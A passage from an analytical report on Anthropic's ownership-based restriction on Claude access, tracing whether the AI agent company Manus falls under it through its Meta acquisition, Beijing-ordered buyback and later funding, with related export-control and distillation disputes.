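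The rule makes it harder for Chinese-controlled companies to build lasting businesses on Claude, even though it can be evaded. An engineer can conceal their identity by using a reseller, but a company cannot easily do so if it sells a well-known product, advertises the models it uses and needs reliable service for thousands of customers. The rule therefore works best against businesses that operate openly, such as Trae. It works worst against covert distillation, which is a serious weakness in a security measure because Anthropic now presents distillation as the greater threat.

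The dispute also concerns Anthropic's commercial interests. Its announcement listed competition among the reasons for the rule, and by June 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* noted that cheap imitations were a material risk for such a company. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The counterargument is that the rule immediately cost Anthropic money and sent customers to its rivals. This makes simple greed an unlikely motive, but a company may also give up some sales now to protect a more valuable lead later. Anthropic probably had both commercial and security motives.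 The commercial one does not make its security claims false, but it is a reason to want evidence for them from somebody other than Anthropic.

Osmonbekov (2026) reported that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In its June letter to senators and White House officials, Anthropic called for penalties on firms that distil American models without permission. Two senators planned an amendment to blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that did so.

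### The export-control order of June 2026

By the time that letter became public, the government had already acted against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had received an order to block both for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

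Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that its own tests had found only a few minor, known weaknesses. The most serious example involved code for exploiting a security flaw. Gizmodo reported that, according to Anthropic, other models could produce the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Blocking Fable would do little to keep that ability from people who could use Kimi instead.

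The order also revived the argument about substitution. Fortune (2026) suggested that it might vindicate China's drive for self-sufficiency, and noted that the four most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, had all come from Chinese companies the week before. The order was issued that same week, so it cannot have caused the ranking, and Fortune attributed the popularity of Chinese models to their balance of price and performance. But the order gave customers outside the United States a new reason to worry about relying on American models.

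Anthropic had chosen to impose the ownership rule. The order took that choice away for these two models and made no distinction between China and American allies. Singapore companies with no Chinese shareholders lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, as did Canadian companies, until it returned worldwide on 1 July.

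## Manus under the rule, from Meta's purchase to Chinese investors

Neither Anthropic nor Manus appears to have said publicly whether the ownership rule covers Manus. The best guide is who owned the company, which changed twice in the year after Anthropic announced the rule. Manus was probably not covered at first, certainly appeared not to be covered under Meta, and is now more likely than not covered.

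### September to December 2025

Manus had four known institutional investors that autumn: Benchmark, Tencent, HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China) and ZhenFund. The Chinese technology site OFweek noted in June 2026 that they had never disclosed how much each put into the $75 million round. But Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported that Benchmark was the largest shareholder before Meta's purchase.

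The largest shareholder need not own a majority, and Benchmark almost certainly did not, since the whole round bought only 15 percent of the company. Unless Benchmark also bought shares from earlier investors, it held at most 15 percent. Each of the three Chinese firms held less than Benchmark, so the three together would have owned under 45 percent, or under 36 percent if Benchmark's stake was nearer the 10 to 12 percent that Interconnected guessed.

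The founders, employees and smaller backers would have held the rest. A founder would rarely own less than 15 percent at this stage, so Caixin's source may have meant the largest outside investor, which would not change the ceiling for the three Chinese firms.

On these figures, Manus did not fit Anthropic's example of a company majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions. Anthropic could still have relied on its broader wording about control and pointed to the founders, the Beijing entity or any special rights the investors held, but there is no sign that it did. Ji was recommending Claude to developers in October, and *Manus 2.0独立回归，直面大厂Agent竞争* (吕, 2026), a later article in the business outlet Yicai, reports that Manus was still building on models from Anthropic and others in December. ByteDance's Trae had lost access to Claude in November. Anthropic may have judged Manus eligible,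 or it may not have checked.

Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year*, a profile for investors, discussed Manus's retreat from China alongside Anthropic's restriction and American regulation. It gave no evidence that Anthropic had raised the matter with Manus.

### Under Meta

Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025 without disclosing the price, which the Wall Street Journal put at more than $2 billion. According to the Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), a Meta spokesperson promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services and operations in China.

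Manus now belonged to a company in California. If Meta kept that promise, Manus had no Chinese shareholders left, so no method of counting stakes could produce a Chinese majority. The founders still ran the business, and Xiao said the deal would not change "how decisions are made", but Meta could now overrule them.

The sale therefore helped Manus's access to Claude in a way that the move to Singapore could not, because the ownership rule applies regardless of location. However, no account of the sale gives access to Claude as a reason for it. Xiao spoke of "a stronger, more sustainable foundation", which could refer to Meta's money, its computing power or its billions of users. The price was also about four times what investors had paid in April, which is reason enough to sell. *Manus 16个月* (2026), an account on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), says that Mark Zuckerberg pushed the talks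 personally and that they took only about ten days. The founders therefore seem more likely to have accepted a very good offer than to have been looking for a way to keep a supplier.

Meta's promise to remove the Chinese shareholders addressed both Anthropic's ban and American criticism of the Benchmark deal.

Manus kept using Claude while Meta owned it. Manus' *Built-in AI Capabilities*, a guide for people who build web applications with Manus, listed ten models in mid-2026, including four Claude models. Anthropic had released all four after it announced the ownership rule. Manus' *Data retention policy*, a disclosure for the workplace chat service Slack that dates from before Manus left Meta, listed the models the company used as "ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini" and said the providers had agreed not to keep any of its data.

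### Beijing's order and the buyback

China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) began investigating almost as soon as Meta announced the deal. In March 2026, authorities barred Xiao and Ji from leaving China and summoned them to Beijing for questioning, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026). On 27 April, the NDRC prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to undo it. Huxiu called the deal the first foreign purchase of an AI company that China had publicly blocked under its 2021 security review rules.

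The official notice was very short. Huxiu attributes the decision to three concerns: Manus had done its core research in China, its technology might need an export licence, and its training data might have left the country unlawfully. On this reading, where engineers had developed the product mattered more than where the company was registered. State television described the practice Beijing wanted to stop as companies "bathing" before going overseas, according to *消息称腾讯将从 Meta 手中接下股份，成为 Manus 最大股东* (杨, 2026), a report on the news site DoNews.

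The travel ban suggests that ownership is an unreliable measure of Chinese control. Manus had an American owner and a Singapore headquarters, but Chinese officials could still stop two of its three founders from leaving China and force a sale. This supports Anthropic's argument that Beijing can compel companies abroad. A check of Manus's shareholders would have found nothing wrong when Beijing was exerting the most pressure.

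Reversing the purchase took four months. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data at the start of June and told employees to move their projects elsewhere. The founders looked for about $1 billion from outside investors, and Bloomberg reported that they might put in some of their own money to reach the $2 billion. The earlier investors had already received their share of Meta's payment, and the venture funds had passed it on to their own backers. HSG and ZhenFund did not ask for that money back and planned to use newly raised funds instead, according to 智东西's *135亿！Manus收购案重大转机，传腾讯出手* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

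On 11 August, Manus announced that it would leave Meta. Caixin reported the next day that Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund and others had bought the company for $2 billion, and that Benchmark had not taken part. Manus resumed independent operation on 1 September under its three founders. The investors seem to have done well, since annual recurring revenue had grown under Meta from $100 million to between $400 million and $500 million. However, Huxiu warned that much of this revenue might disappear without Meta's platforms.

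### Do Chinese companies own more than half?

In the buyback, Tencent led a group that bought control of Manus, and Caixin's source says it became the largest shareholder by taking over Benchmark's former stake. Dina (2026), in *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, relayed a Financial Times report that Tencent would remain a minority holder, and a source quoted by DoNews agreed. The two descriptions are compatible, since Tencent would hold less than 30 percent if it recovered its old stake of under 15 percent and added Benchmark's.

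For the ownership rule, the combined Chinese stake matters more, at least if Anthropic adds unrelated shareholders together. The reports support different estimates:

- If the three Chinese firms took back their old stakes and Tencent added Benchmark's, they held less than 60 percent, or less than 48 percent if Benchmark had owned 12 percent.
- If the founders followed their plan to raise $1 billion at a $2 billion valuation, outside investors held half.
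- If Chinese investors paid the full $2 billion, as The Information's sources expected, they held nearly everything. This is probably too high, because DoNews reported that the founders were also to join the buyback.

The October funding round increased all of these figures except the highest. Butterfly Effect announced on 8 October that it had raised more than $500 million. TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026) reports that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined it. The company did not give a valuation, but *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that investors expected to value it at $4 billion.

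If that figure includes the new money, the round sold about 12.5 percent of the company and reduced every earlier stake by one eighth. Suppose Chinese companies owned a share *s* before the round and bought all the new shares. Their share afterwards was:

0.875 × *s* + 12.5%

This exceeds 50 percent if *s* was above about 43 percent. Two of the three estimates are well above that, and the first may also be above it.

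The location of the investors could change the result. Tencent is headquartered in Shenzhen, and ZhenFund and IDG Capital are headquartered in Beijing. HSG works mainly from mainland China and Hong Kong, neither of which Anthropic serves. Boyu is harder to place because it started in Hong Kong and also has an office in Singapore. If Anthropic treated Boyu as a Singapore firm, and Boyu had bought the entire round, the other Chinese companies would have needed to own about 57 percent before it.

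A venture firm usually invests through partnerships, often registered in places such as the Cayman Islands, with money from investors in many countries. Anthropic also did not explain in its announcement whether the rule counts the headquarters of the partnership or of the firm that manages it. The firm normally decides how to vote the shares, so counting its headquarters would fit the purpose of the rule better.

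Companies from unsupported regions probably own more than half of Manus. A full list of shareholders could prove this wrong, particularly if it shows the founders kept a large stake.

### The Beijing company and the planned joint venture

Manus's legal structure could settle whether the rule applies, with no need to add up investors' stakes. The National Business Daily article *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) called Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology the parent of Manus. If the Beijing company now owns the Singapore one, a company headquartered in an unsupported region owns all of Manus, and the rule plainly applies.

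One brief news item is weak evidence for such a large change. Corporate records from before the Meta deal show a Cayman company at the top of the group. The October announcement came through an account on the Chinese app WeChat, and the reporter may have used the name of the company that registered the account. TechNode also called Butterfly Effect the parent, but did not specify which company of that name it meant.

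The investors did have plans to bring the company closer to China. The Information reported that Manus was considering a China-registered joint venture between Chinese and foreign shareholders to prepare for a Hong Kong listing. The Chinese investors would put in dollars and could lawfully hold their shares through the venture. The Financial Times reported in July that Manus would keep operating independently from Singapore, but might need to restructure to satisfy Chinese regulators before it could list. Reports of the October round did not mention whether any of this had happened.

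If the joint venture bought the Singapore company, Manus would fit Anthropic's example even if foreigners held most of the joint venture's shares, because its direct owner would be a company based in China. If the joint venture ran only a Chinese business and did not own the Singapore company, the foreign product's position under the rule would not change.

A Hong Kong listing on its own would matter less. Selling shares to the public would dilute the present owners, perhaps to below 50 percent, but it would not remove any control held by a Chinese parent. The prospectus would at least name the main shareholders, so outsiders would no longer have to guess who they are.

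### Which models Manus uses now

Manus still advertised Claude after the buyback. In November 2026, its guide for application builders listed ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and customers could pick one or let the agent choose. Manus charges customers for the tokens, so these requests presumably run through its own accounts with the providers.

This is the best available evidence of continued access, but it is not very strong. The guide covers applications that customers build with Manus, so the agent itself could run on something else. The guide may also be out of date, since companies often forget to update such pages. The mid-2026 version listed Claude Opus 4.7 as the latest Opus model and omitted Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. The count of ten models had not changed by November.

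The April 2025 version of Manus' *Privacy Policy* named an analytics firm among the outside companies that received data, but no model provider.

Manus also did not name its main language models when it launched Manus 2.0 on 28 September. The announcement, reprinted in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026), focused on Cascade, a new version of the software that surrounds the models. In one tested configuration, Cascade used 23.2 percent fewer tokens and cost 32 percent less to run than the previous system, so the cost per token fell by about 11 percent. Cheaper models could explain this, but so could better caching or less time on rented computers.

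In October, Manus told business customers that it "picks the best LLM model for each part of the task", again without naming any. It did name a video model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, so its foreign product was using at least one Chinese model, though for a job that Claude does not do.

None of this shows that Anthropic reviewed Manus after the buyback, granted it an exception or cut it off. Users would probably have noticed if Claude had suddenly disappeared from the applications they had built, and there are no known complaints of this. But Anthropic may need time to act. Trae lost Claude two months after the rule came in, and in November, when Manus was still advertising Claude, it had been independent for only about two months.

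### What could replace Claude

Losing Claude would hurt Manus less now than it would have in 2025. Manus already buys from OpenAI and Google, whose location rules allow customers in Singapore regardless of who their shareholders are.

Price would not be an obstacle. The table applies the prices in Manus's guide to the illustrative 50-step task, in which the model reads 2.55 million tokens and writes 25,500. The totals exclude caching, which would lower them.

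| Model | Cost of the task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $3.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $8.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $13.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | $13.52 |

A cheaper model that makes more mistakes can still cost more per finished task, and Manus has published no comparison of how its agent performs with each model. Ji's preference for Claude dates from October 2025, several model generations ago, so it is a poor guide to which model is best now. OpenAI or Google could also copy Anthropic's rule.

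Open-weight models would remove that danger, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded. Many of the most popular are Chinese. Ji rejected open models in 2025 partly because caching was hard to run across many machines, but specialist firms now host such models. Manus has begun working with some of these firms through Manus Flex, a feature launched on 29 September that lets users run the agent on models they pay for themselves. Its first partners were OpenRouter, Fireworks and Modal, whose representative mentioned open models.

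Flex could also change who needs Anthropic's permission. Users supply their own key, and the provider bills them instead of Manus. If an American company used its own key to run Manus on Claude, Anthropic's customer would be American, even though the requests passed through software from a company that may be under Chinese control. The ownership rule does not clearly address this arrangement. Anthropic could object that it still lets a Chinese-controlled product benefit from Claude. Manus did not name Anthropic among the partners.

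According to 智东西's *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026), Manus 2.0 is only for users abroad, and the company is assembling a team to build a product for the Chinese market. None of Manus's three American suppliers serves China, so Manus will have to make its agent work well on Chinese models, as it promised to do with Qwen in March 2025. If it succeeds, it will also have a tested replacement for Claude in the product it sells abroad.
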